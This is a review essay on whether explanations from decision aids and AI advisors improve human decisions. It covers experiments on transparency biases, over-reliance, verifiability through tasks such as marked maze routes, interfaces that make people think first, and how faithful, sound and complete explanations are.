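Solomon complains that research on transparency has often failed to distinguish understanding how a system works from preferring how it works, and loosely sorts users into three kinds:

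- people who do not understand the method
- people who understand it and think it effective
- people who understand it and think it ineffective

Suppose a recommender suggests a film because people with similar past ratings enjoyed it. Ann doesn't know why the recommender chose it. Ben and Carla do, but Ben thinks people who share his taste are the best guide he could have, while Carla thinks other people's ratings are worthless. Ben and Carla would do equally well on a test of how the recommender works, but Ben is likely to watch the film and Carla is likely to skip it, possibly without either of them having thought about the film itself.

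If this view is right, showing the method should make people like Ben follow more advice, both good and bad, and make people like Carla follow less of both. The persuasion view does not lead to this prediction. In a group with similar numbers of each, average agreement might hardly change, even though seeing the method had influenced everyone.

Solomon also suggests why this could harm decisions. People use an aid because they face a difficult choice, and they may be even less sure what makes a good algorithm than what makes a good choice. Many could judge the recommendation better than the computation behind it, so focusing on the computation misdirects their attention.

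### Four biases

Solomon ran three experiments, two on baseball and one on exercise, and reports four influences on whether users agreed with recommendations. Solomon calls each influence a bias because it was associated with more agreement even when the recommendations were equally good.

| Bias | What went with more agreement | Experiment | Did Solomon vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customization | Having set up the aid oneself | First baseball experiment, exercise experiment | Yes |
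| Expectations | Expecting the aid to do well, before seeing its advice | Second baseball experiment | Yes |
| Consistency | Advice that fitted the aid's settings | First baseball experiment | No |
| Transparency | Feeling that one understood the aid | Exercise experiment | No |

The last column matters because varying a factor at random can show that it causes agreement. The transparency bias, the most relevant to whether aids should explain themselves, lacks that support.

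### The baseball experiments

In both baseball experiments, people recruited online predicted the scores of 12 past Major League games from statistics about two unnamed teams. An aid suggested a score for each game, supposedly after giving extra weight to certain statistics, such as home runs. Solomon had actually fixed the suggestions in advance, so that eight were exactly right and four named the wrong winner.

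In the first experiment, 49 of the 168 participants chose which statistics the aid would emphasise, and the other 119 used settings chosen by someone with similar opinions about baseball statistics. Those who chose their own settings backed the aid's winner about 7 percentage points more often. They did not earn more points, because they accepted more of both the right and the wrong suggestions.

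However, their expectations of the aid's performance were no higher than those of the other participants. Approval of the method therefore cannot explain the customization bias. Taking part in the setup seems to matter for some other reason, which Solomon leaves open. It could be the effort involved, for example, or a sense of control.

Better evidence for the argument about approval comes from participants' ratings, made before the game, of how useful each statistic would be to a computer. Participants who gave higher ratings to the statistics the aid used expected it to do better, and those who expected it to do better followed it more. The argument requires these links from method to expectation to agreement, but they are only correlations. The ratings also provide little evidence about people like Carla, because hardly anyone gave the statistics the aid used an average rating below the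 middle of the scale.

The same data suggest that participants considered the advice itself as well as their opinion of the aid. The odds that a participant would back the winner the aid suggested were about five times as high when the suggestion was right as when it was wrong. They were about four times as high for participants with the highest expectations of the aid as for those with the lowest.

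The consistency bias is harder to interpret. Participants were more likely to accept a suggestion if the team it favoured was stronger in the statistics the aid emphasised. The odds of acceptance were about four times as high when that team led in all of those statistics as when it led in none. The effect was similar whether or not participants had chosen the settings, so they were not simply picking statistics to confirm a hunch. Solomon suggests that people may mistake signs that the algorithm worked as intended for signs that its advice is good.

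But participants could also see the statistics. A team that leads in home runs and pitching is a sensible choice, and someone who chose it may have been checking the suggestion against those figures. Solomon's analysis accounted for whether each suggestion was right, but not for how strongly the visible statistics favoured the suggested winner. The result could therefore reflect scrutiny of the advice itself, which approval of the method is supposed to replace.

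In the second experiment, Solomon tried to change people's expectations directly. None of the 62 participants could adjust the aid. Half read that its suggestions earned an average of 18 out of 20 points, that its data had no known errors, and that it emphasised statistics most people consider informative. The rest read that it averaged 12 points and that its data had errors and omissions, and their version emphasised statistics most people consider uninformative. The real average was 15 points for both groups.

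Before seeing each suggestion, people given the favourable description thought the aid had an 84% chance of naming the right winner, compared with 68% in the other group. Solomon's estimate implies that, by raising expectations, the favourable description made people about 12 percentage points more likely to back the aid's winner. Higher expectations also went with slightly better decisions, since most of the suggestions were right.

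This is good evidence that people's beliefs about an aid change how they treat its advice. It is weaker evidence that approval of the method does so, because only the choice of statistics concerned the method. The average score is a track record, and relying more on an aid with a better record is reasonable. In pilot tests without the difference in statistics, expectations differed only moderately, so the method may have contributed something, but the experiment cannot separate its contribution from the rest.

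Calling the result a bias is also debatable. Participants who believed that the aid averaged 18 points were right to follow it more closely, given what they knew, so any mistake they made was in believing the instructions.

### The exercise experiment

For the third experiment, Solomon built an aid whose settings actually changed its recommendations. It suggested exercise activities from a list of 44 that included bowling, squats and surfing.

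Solomon assigned participants preferences, scored each choice by how well it matched them, and paid participants accordingly. Each set of preferences specified a high or low level for each of five attributes, and matching all five earned 80 points. For example, a participant might get 30 points for an activity that is fun, 20 for one with little aerobic exercise, 15 for one that needs few people, 10 for one that is convenient and 5 for one that is easy. Bowling would earn 55 points for being fun, gentle and easy, but none for the other two attributes, because it needs a group and is not convenient.

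In all, 155 people completed the study, and Solomon kept 148 for the analysis. Each person made ten choices, with different preferences each time, and saw a score after every choice. There were four groups:

- One group chose without an aid.
- Another group set three controls, for how intense and how sociable the activity should be and which muscles it should work, and then saw the five activities that fitted best.
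- Another saw five recommendations with no controls and no explanation. These came from lists that people in a pilot study had produced for the same preferences.
- The last group saw both kinds of list.

The average recommendation was worth about the same in each aided group, between 45 and 46.5 points.

Solomon's figures imply that participants without an aid earned about 53 points per round, and no group with an aid differed significantly from them. But the recommendations clearly influenced people. Aided participants earned roughly half a point more for each extra point that the recommendations on the screen were worth on average.

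These results would be consistent with each other if the aid helped on some rounds and misled people on others. The best recommendation on the screen was worth at least 65 points on average, well above what people scored alone, so a user who always spotted it would have gained a lot. Participants did better than if they had picked from the list at random, so they were using some judgement, but they often missed the best option.

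People who had set the controls were again more likely to choose something the aid recommended, with odds about 1.7 times those of the group without controls. In the group that saw both lists, 79% of the choices that appeared on only one list came from the customised one. This is a stronger test of the customization bias than the baseball game, where the settings did nothing. But a list built from people's own settings is more likely to reflect how they were already thinking about the choice, so they might have picked many of the same activities without it.

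After the last round, participants rated three statements from 1 to 5: that they understood why the aid made its suggestions, that the suggestions made sense, and that the logic behind them was clear. Each extra point was associated with odds of choosing a recommended activity that were about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high (an increase of 0.31 to 0.40 in log-odds). From a starting probability of 60%, that would be a rise to between 67% and 69%. The analysis controlled for the average quality of the recommendations, the assigned preferences and the version of the aid. Solomon calls this link the transparency bias.

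### Whether the link is a transparency bias

The three statements measure only perceived transparency, and the group without controls shows how much this can differ from real understanding. Nobody told these participants where their recommendations came from, but their average ratings were still slightly above the middle of the scale, between 3.2 and 3.4. Solomon reports that perceived transparency was associated with agreement within this group too. Since the aid had not shown them its method, they may have guessed at one and liked their guess, but their ratings could equally reflect how sensible the recommendations looked.

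One of the statements is close to a question about the quality of the advice, since someone can agree that the suggestions "made sense" simply because they were good. None of the three statements is about whether the method was good, so the experiment cannot distinguish participants like Ben from participants like Carla. If many participants had been like Carla, greater understanding would have been associated with less agreement.

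Solomon acknowledges that the timing leaves other explanations open. Participants rated the aid after seeing ten scores, so those who had done well by following it may have decided that its logic must be clear. Others may have wanted to justify having followed it. Participants who had ignored the aid had little reason to say they understood it, and in the group without controls, only 66% said they had used it to help them decide.

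A general tendency to trust decision aids could also explain part of the link. It correlated at about 0.45 with perceived transparency, and it strongly predicted agreement in another of Solomon's models. Solomon left it out of the transparency models because of that correlation, which is a weak reason, since two predictors correlated at 0.45 can normally go into the same model. In an ordinary regression, including both would make each estimate only about 12% less precise.

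The published figures allow a rough idea of how much this matters. A point of general trust went with log-odds of agreement that were higher by about 0.50, and a point of perceived transparency with about 0.35 on average. If the two measures vary by the same amount, the part of the link that belongs to perceived transparency alone is about:

(0.35 − 0.45 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.45²) = 0.16

So more than half of the link could arise because people who trust decision aids in general both follow them more and feel that they understand them better. This estimate is approximate, partly because the figure for trust comes from two of the three aided groups. But with an effect this small, the experiment might not have detected a link.

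Even if feeling informed does cause agreement, people might be right to agree more. Solomon's transparency models predict whether people chose a recommended activity, not how many points they earned. The models hold the quality of the recommendations constant, but this does not show that feeling informed was as strongly linked to agreement for bad lists as for good ones. People who understood the task well might have recognised good recommendations more often and, for the same reason, thought that the aid made sense. The models could not distinguish this good judgement from bias.

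### When it is reasonable to judge the method

People often cannot judge advice directly. Someone choosing a pension cannot check whether a recommended mix of shares and bonds will do well over thirty years, but she can ask how the aid arrived at it. If the aid assumed that she would retire at 55 and she plans to work until 70, she has reason to doubt the recommendation.

In a two-option choice, a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong does best to follow all of it or none of it, depending on how often the aid is right (p in the scoring formula). The aid's method can help her estimate p. Defenders of the error-detection argument hope that users will find the particular cases in which the aid is wrong, but knowing p does not help them do this.

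Whether judging the method improves decisions depends on how closely users' approval matches the quality of the aid. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time on her own meets two kinds of aid equally often, one right 80% of the time and the other 40%. She would be right 60% of the time if she always followed the aids, and also if she always ignored them. If she can identify the kind of aid from its method three times out of four, and follows only the aids she approves of, she is right 65% of the time. If her judgment of the method is no better than a coin toss, she is still right only 60% of the time, and the effort of judging is wasted.

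In the baseball experiments, the aid gave the same suggestions whatever statistics users were told it used, so their approval could not reflect differences in the quality of its advice. This let Solomon isolate the effect of people's beliefs, but it also guaranteed that judging the method would be useless. Outside an experiment, an aid that uses informative data usually gives better advice than one that does not.

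Some evidence suggests that liking the method can be a good guide where tastes differ. Solomon describes controlled experiments from 2006 in which Aksoy and colleagues varied how closely a recommender's logic matched the user's own way of deciding. A close match helped people make better decisions and made them prefer the recommender. This is plausible because a recommender that gives most weight to price is likely to suit someone who cares most about price. But the recommender in the experiments added up four weighted scores and described the formula clearly. People may be much worse at judging a method they see only in part.

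If users can get an aid's track record, it is usually a more direct guide to p than the aid's logic. The method becomes more useful when the record might not carry over to a new situation. For instance, a clinical aid might have an excellent record at one hospital because it has learned which scanner the doctors there use for their sickest patients. That record would mislead a doctor at another hospital, but an accurate account of the method would not.

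### Later experiments on methods and reasons

A direct test of Solomon's argument would vary how much people approve of a method while keeping the advice the same. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) came close to this in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, in which 216 participants in the United Kingdom judged whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won a football match. For each case, they saw 12 facts and gave an answer. If a machine learning model's answer differed, they saw it and could change their own.

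The model used six of the 12 facts. Kornowicz and Thommes varied who was said to have selected those six: experts, an algorithm or both together. The facts and the advice were the same in every version.

Participants who could choose among these methods preferred the combination, which got 48% of their 218 choices, compared with 32% for experts and 20% for the algorithm. But neither the method nor being able to choose it had a significant effect on how often people switched to the model's answer. Kornowicz and Thommes conclude that people's stated preferences had little influence on what they did.

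This counts against the idea that approval of a method reliably carries over to its advice, but the result is imprecise. People switched somewhat more often when they believed that experts, rather than an algorithm, had selected the facts, and the margin of error includes differences larger than the link Solomon found with perceived transparency. It also allows for an effect of choosing the method as large as the customization bias in the baseball game. Moreover, the choice of inputs is only one part of a method, and a user might prefer that experts select the facts but not care enough to change her mind about a patient.

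Other parts of a method may matter more. Kornowicz and Thommes describe an experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova in which letting people choose the algorithm that would be trained made them less averse to using it, while letting them change its inputs did not. But choosing a method gives people a sense of control as well as a method they like, so the effect, as with Solomon's customization results, may not come from approval of the method.

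In the 2024 experiment, the model was right in 62% of the cases where participants disagreed with it. Participants switched to its answer in only 45% of these cases and ended up right in 47%. If approving of the method had made them follow the advice uncritically, they would have been right in 62%.

Giving reasons does not always increase agreement either. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios with 400 participants, adding a rationale to an AI's recommendation had no detectable effect on how close people's final portfolios were to the recommendation. People who started far from it mostly stayed far from it. This average result could reflect a rationale that made little difference to anyone, or one that moved some people closer because they liked the reasoning and others further away because they disliked it.

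Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated people's response to an advisor's reasons from their response to its conclusion. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the replies might be:

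- go to the party, because being there shows that you care
- go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation
- stay at home, because caring for your friend also means not overextending yourself

Participants most often wanted to ask the advisor that appealed to their values but recommended the other option. It received 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched them on both and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. People evidently respond to reasons separately from conclusions, as Solomon assumes. But when two advisors both recommended the option that fitted a person's values, the one with matching reasons was not significantly more popular. Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted an alternative view that still started from what they cared about.

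The preference faded when participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisors would say. If people had been judging the method and applying that judgement to its future advice, the preference should have lasted. The share who preferred to use no advisor at all rose from 12% when the advisor would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them.

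Participants chose whom to ask for advice, so their choices do not show whether they would have followed it. The dilemmas also had no right answers. Park and colleagues inferred which option each person favoured from the questionnaire instead of asking directly, so some participants may have chosen the advisor who opposed their inferred preference because they agreed with that advisor's recommendation.

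## The view that explanations help only when they make checking easier

People can like an aid's method or reasons without knowing whether its advice is right. Some researchers therefore argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the user check the answer with less effort than it would take to solve the problem alone.

Suppose an aid recommends one of four exits from a large maze. Finding the right exit without help could take several minutes, but if the aid marks its route, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall. Now suppose a clinical aid diagnoses pneumonia and lists the weights it gave to the patient's fever, cough and age. The list may describe the calculation perfectly, but the doctor still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia.

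On this view, we should expect the mixed results, because researchers have tested explanations that differ greatly in how easily people can check them. Most of these explanations would persuade people without informing them, but over-reliance should fall wherever checking is easy.

### How a good aid can make a person worse

The arithmetic behind this view is older than most of the experiments. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time alone. She knows the aid makes mistakes, so she considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. But she can't tell good advice from bad, so the advice she accepts is still right only 70% of the time. When she rejects a recommendation, she has less time left to solve the problem herself, and her accuracy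 drops to 40%. Overall, her accuracy is:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

She would have done better without the aid, and better still by always following its advice. Much of her loss in accuracy comes from the time she spends considering the advice. If that took no time, she would be right 65% of the time, which is more often than when she works alone but less often than the aid.

The scoring formula for two options assumed that anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the answer right. Lehner and colleagues drop that assumption. If r is the probability that the user is right after rejecting advice, then:

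accuracy = pa + r[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The table applies this to their examples. In each one, the person is right 60% of the time when deciding alone and 40% of the time after rejecting advice.

| User | Aid is right (p) | Follows right advice (a) | Follows wrong advice (b) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell right advice from wrong | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Can tell to some extent | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
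| Can tell very well, with a weaker aid | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.68 |

Only the user in the last row does better than both the aid and herself alone. Rearranging the formula shows that, with an aid that is right 70% of the time, she does better than the aid only if she is more than 3.5 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If considering advice took no time, so that r stayed at 0.6, about 1.6 times would be enough. An explanation that is quick to check can both improve her judgement of the advice and leave her more time.

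Using an aid selectively can also improve decisions if the user knows her own limits. Suppose she correctly predicts 70% of the time whether she would get a problem right, and consults the aid, which is right 70% of the time, only when she expects to fail. She would then be right 74% of the time without any explanation. This assumes that she makes the prediction instantly and that the aid is equally accurate on the problems she finds hard.

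In practice, people and aids may do poorly on the same problems, especially if the aid is designed to imitate human experts. Lehner and colleagues judged that such overlap usually does little harm, but in their example the user's accuracy after rejection also returned to 60%. If the user in the middle row stayed at 40% after rejection, and could solve only problems that the aid also solves, her overall accuracy would fall from 66% to 61%.

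Lehner and colleagues warn against assuming that users can recognise bad advice. A user who is right less often than the aid is unlikely to be able to tell when it is wrong before doing any work of her own. But if the advice is easy to check, she could plausibly catch the aid's errors, because recognising a right answer can be much easier than finding one.

### Mazes with marked routes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people check an aid more when checking takes little effort and mistakes have serious consequences. They ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so neither deferring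 to the AI nor ignoring it was obviously better. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a highlighted route to it, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50) mazes. The highlighted route clearly reduced over-reliance only in the large mazes, where it also raised accuracy in an unplanned analysis. It made no detectable difference in the small mazes, presumably because finding the exit took little more effort than checking the route.

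The researchers had also predicted an improvement in medium mazes but did not find one. The benefit in large mazes is fairly secure, because it appeared again in a later experiment. The evidence that the benefit grows with difficulty is weaker, because the margins of error for medium and large mazes overlap widely.

The second experiment provides better evidence about the cause because it changed the effort of checking while keeping the content of the explanation the same. Another 170 people received the route as a list of directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right". In both medium and large mazes, they followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the highlighted route. An unplanned analysis found no difference between them and people who saw no explanation. Both formats showed the AI's complete route, so both should have helped if showing the logic were enough. Contrary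 to what the persuasion view would predict, the written directions didn't make people more compliant.

In an exploratory experiment, the suggested route turned blue once it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, although they faced only about 45 of them in total. The design also requires software that can detect when a route crosses a wall, and that software could withdraw the suggestion instead.

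A group of 114 people also over-relied less on the aid when they could earn 50 cents for each correct maze than when they could earn 1 cent. If an aid is wrong a fifth of the time, correcting its mistakes is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one, so people have less reason to check the aid's answers when the reward is low.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations by having 76 participants choose between working without one for 100 credits and working with one for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People preferred the explanations that saved them more work. But the highlighted route had not detectably reduced over-reliance in medium mazes, so they may have valued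 it for convenience rather than for better decisions.

### When an explanation can verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extends the argument from mazes to decision aids in general. Fok and Weld hold that explanations produce human-AI synergy only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a marked maze to NP-complete problems in computing, whose solutions are quick to check but probably take a very long time to find.

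In one of their examples, Avery sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy and gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations let Avery recognise every correct suggestion, Avery can accept those and classify the other images alone. Avery is then right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time. An aid much less accurate than its user can therefore help if its answers are easy to check, whereas the better aid that Lehner and colleagues imagined harmed a user who could not check it.

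Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, explanations allowed verification, and people with an AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. These included trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and the mazes. In 21, explanations did not allow verification, and people with an AI did not outperform both. In the other three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, people with an AI did outperform both, but they also did so when they saw only its recommendation and confidence.

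This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had appeared. They count written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for the law school questions. This distinction is plausible but hard to establish independently. The maze experiments are better evidence, because Vasconcelos and colleagues chose the formats before seeing how people behaved with them.

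Whether an explanation verifies an answer depends on the question as much as on the type of explanation, as several of Fok and Weld's examples illustrate:

- A marked route that crosses a wall is clearly invalid, but the maze may still have another way out.
- If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one of them settles nothing. Routes to all three would.
- A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Einstein was born, but one from a film review can't settle whether the whole review is positive.
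- An AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung has plainly reasoned badly, but the patient may still have cancer.

Fok and Weld did not test the second example, which is a conjecture. The last example shows why finding a flaw in an aid's logic helps users only to a limited extent. A doctor who sees the bad reason may reject a correct diagnosis, and even if she doesn't, she still has to examine the scan from the beginning. Fok and Weld also think such obvious flaws are rare, because an AI can easily make a bad decision for a credible reason.

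Whether an explanation makes checking easier also depends on what the user knows. Fok and Weld cite Laughlin and Ellis (1986), who found that a group solving mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it and the others knew enough to follow. By the same reasoning, an image that lets a radiologist verify a diagnosis may not help the patient verify it.

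### Interfaces that make people think first

People may not check an answer even when they easily could. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise failed to recognise it in the photograph. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive user could notice that one was missing.

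Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table combines these last three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
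| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Thinking first reduced over-reliance on the AI in choosing an ingredient, but it did not significantly improve accuracy across all the meals. Judging from the averages, participants who thought first found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the advice immediately. They probably rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which proposes a measure of how well justifications help users tell right answers from wrong ones, interprets the experiment similarly.

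Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, but the data support this only in part. The designs that made participants think first got slightly lower ratings for trust and willingness to use them, though neither difference was significant. Participants found these designs more complex but not more difficult.

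The claim that the better designs were less popular rests mainly on correlations. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But trusting people tend to accept more of an aid's mistakes whatever its design, so these correlations do not establish the claim.

Preference and performance conflicted more clearly among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thought. Being made to think first significantly lowered their trust, from 3.89 to 3.56, and their willingness to use the system, from 3.75 to 3.44. But when the AI was wrong, they made the best overall choice more often, in 11% of cases against 2%. In the other half, neither the ratings nor this measure of performance changed significantly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people in general like the most effective designs least.

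### Sources, passages and arguments

Experiments with language models have compared explanations with material people can check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether each answer was correct, included an explanation, and included links to sources.

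Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones, as the conditional view predicts. Both made participants more confident and led them to see the answer as better justified.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even compared with wrong answers that had no explanation. This result may depend on the particular questions, since only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) similarly distinguishes cues that make checking easier from cues that make an answer look more authoritative.

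Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows of the table were calculated for this report from the paper's figures for accuracy and acceptance.

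| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with the written explanation were much worse at detecting errors. They were also the fastest, so quick decisions do not show that checking has become easier. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) also reports that analogies and conversational explanations may give people an illusion of understanding that leads to over-reliance.

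The instructions may have exaggerated the effect. Irons and colleagues told this group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer, so participants had some reason to treat its explanation as a second opinion. The result is still a useful warning about products that present a justification as a check.

Citing sources does not fully prevent over-reliance, even among professionals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions on dermatology questions with help from a language model that cited passages from its sources. The researchers did not warn them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they should not have.

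People can follow wrong advice even when they look at the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of the 208 participants opened both available documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants still followed about 36% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 73% of its right advice. Documents can be incomplete or hard to interpret, and opening one takes less effort than working out whether it supports the claim.

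Another approach, which its supporters call evaluative AI, presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes it as a better way to calibrate trust, but notes that it takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The approach could improve decisions by making users weigh the options, but it does not necessarily make checking easier. When Bansal and colleagues showed people the evidence on both sides, participants followed wrong advice less often but did worse overall.

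Making checking easier might also fail where people copy one another. In a simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), easier checking was not enough to prevent widespread over-reliance, because people still followed others who had not checked. Letting people see that others had checked worked much better. The people were simulated, so these findings still need to be tested in an experiment with real people.

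### When nobody can check the answer

One objection to the conditional view is that people want help most when checking is hardest. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment or a judge deciding on bail cannot confirm advice just by looking at it, as someone can with a marked route. Fok and Weld largely accept this, and think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. When an outcome depends partly on chance or on what someone will later choose to do, nothing in the case file can fully verify a prediction.

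One reply is that a problem can be hard to solve but easy to check. The large mazes were the hardest to solve, and explanations clearly reduced over-reliance on them. Users can also verify part of a recommendation. Even if a doctor can't confirm that a treatment will work, she can check that the patient has no allergy to it and that a cited guideline recommends it. Such checks would catch false evidence, but not poor judgement about how much each piece of evidence should count.

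Partial checks seem to become less useful as answers get more complicated. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the written explanation. They also appeared more accurate than those with three paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Citations can also become too numerous to check. The physician study excluded the 11% of questions for which the model cited more than five passages, because reading them all would have taken too long.

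When checking is impossible or too slow, users have to rely on the aid's track record, as shown by published tests or feedback on past cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which clinicians said they had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

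## Whether the explanation shown is the system's actual reasoning

An aid's explanation often does not describe how the aid reached its recommendation, although people who study the explanation before following the aid usually assume that it does. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the aid's actual reasoning, and users can rarely judge this by reading it.

If a video shop recommends the film most popular among people who rented a customer's last choice, it can show the customer the whole model, including the rental counts. The regressions that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used to price apartments were also simple enough to show in full.

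If the shop uses a neural network, Dev could not follow the full computation, but the shop can fit a simpler model to the network's recommendations and show him that instead. For example, the rule "recommend thrillers to people who have rented at least three" might reproduce 90% of the network's recommendations. The rule cannot explain the other 10%, where it would have recommended something else. Even where the two agree, the network may have used different information, such as which customers rent on Friday nights.

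In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn against using explanations that only approximate a black box in medicine, because the black box still makes the decision. They call the resulting false impression of understanding "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

The shop could also quote critics who praised the thriller. This is a justification, since the critics' opinions played no part in the recommendation. It may be true, and it may help Dev more than the rental records would. But if the shop has confused Dev's rentals with his brother's, he could discover the mistake from an accurate account of the records but not from the critics' praise.

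### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish two ways an explanation can fall short, in soundness and in completeness. Soundness is the extent to which each part is true of the system. Completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system.

In the earlier film example, three neighbours with similarity weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 rated a film 5, 4 and 1. An explanation that lists only the 5 and the 4 is sound but incomplete. An explanation that calls the prediction a plain average of all three ratings includes every neighbour but is unsound, because the system weighted the ratings.

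Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender found artists through 15 listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each making a prediction from features such as loudness and tempo. The most sound explanations showed some of the actual trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree trained to imitate all 100, or a tree with only one feature. More complete explanations added the system's confidence and more of the similar listeners, and the most complete also included a diagram of the whole process.

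After each song, participants said why they thought the system had recommended it. The researchers scored their understanding by subtracting the number of wrong statements from the number of right ones. Participants who were shown explanations that were both highly sound and highly complete got three of the top four scores.

Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with the most complete explanations correctly named an average of 5.5 features the system used, compared with 4.3 for the others, and named fewer wrong ones. People who saw the actual trees expressed uncertainty or wanted more detail about twice as often as those who saw simplified versions. But the three lowest ratings for trust in the explanations came from people whose explanations were complete but unsound, and one of them could not understand why the recommender kept using loudness.

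With only four or five people in each group, these differences could easily have arisen by chance. Any benefit may also have come more from the diagram than from completeness in general. A more robust finding is that every participant at some point assumed the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of what it used.

### What wrong explanations do

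*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be before people can learn from it. The 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted that stretch, but for three of the four groups the researchers shifted it to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 more.

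People with fully correct heatmaps predicted 69% of the AI's classifications, compared with 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% in the other groups and the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the 69% and 62.5% groups was inconclusive, but most of the benefit had disappeared by 70% coverage. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could describe the feature the AI used. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct, so perceived transparency is least informative when the explanation is poor.

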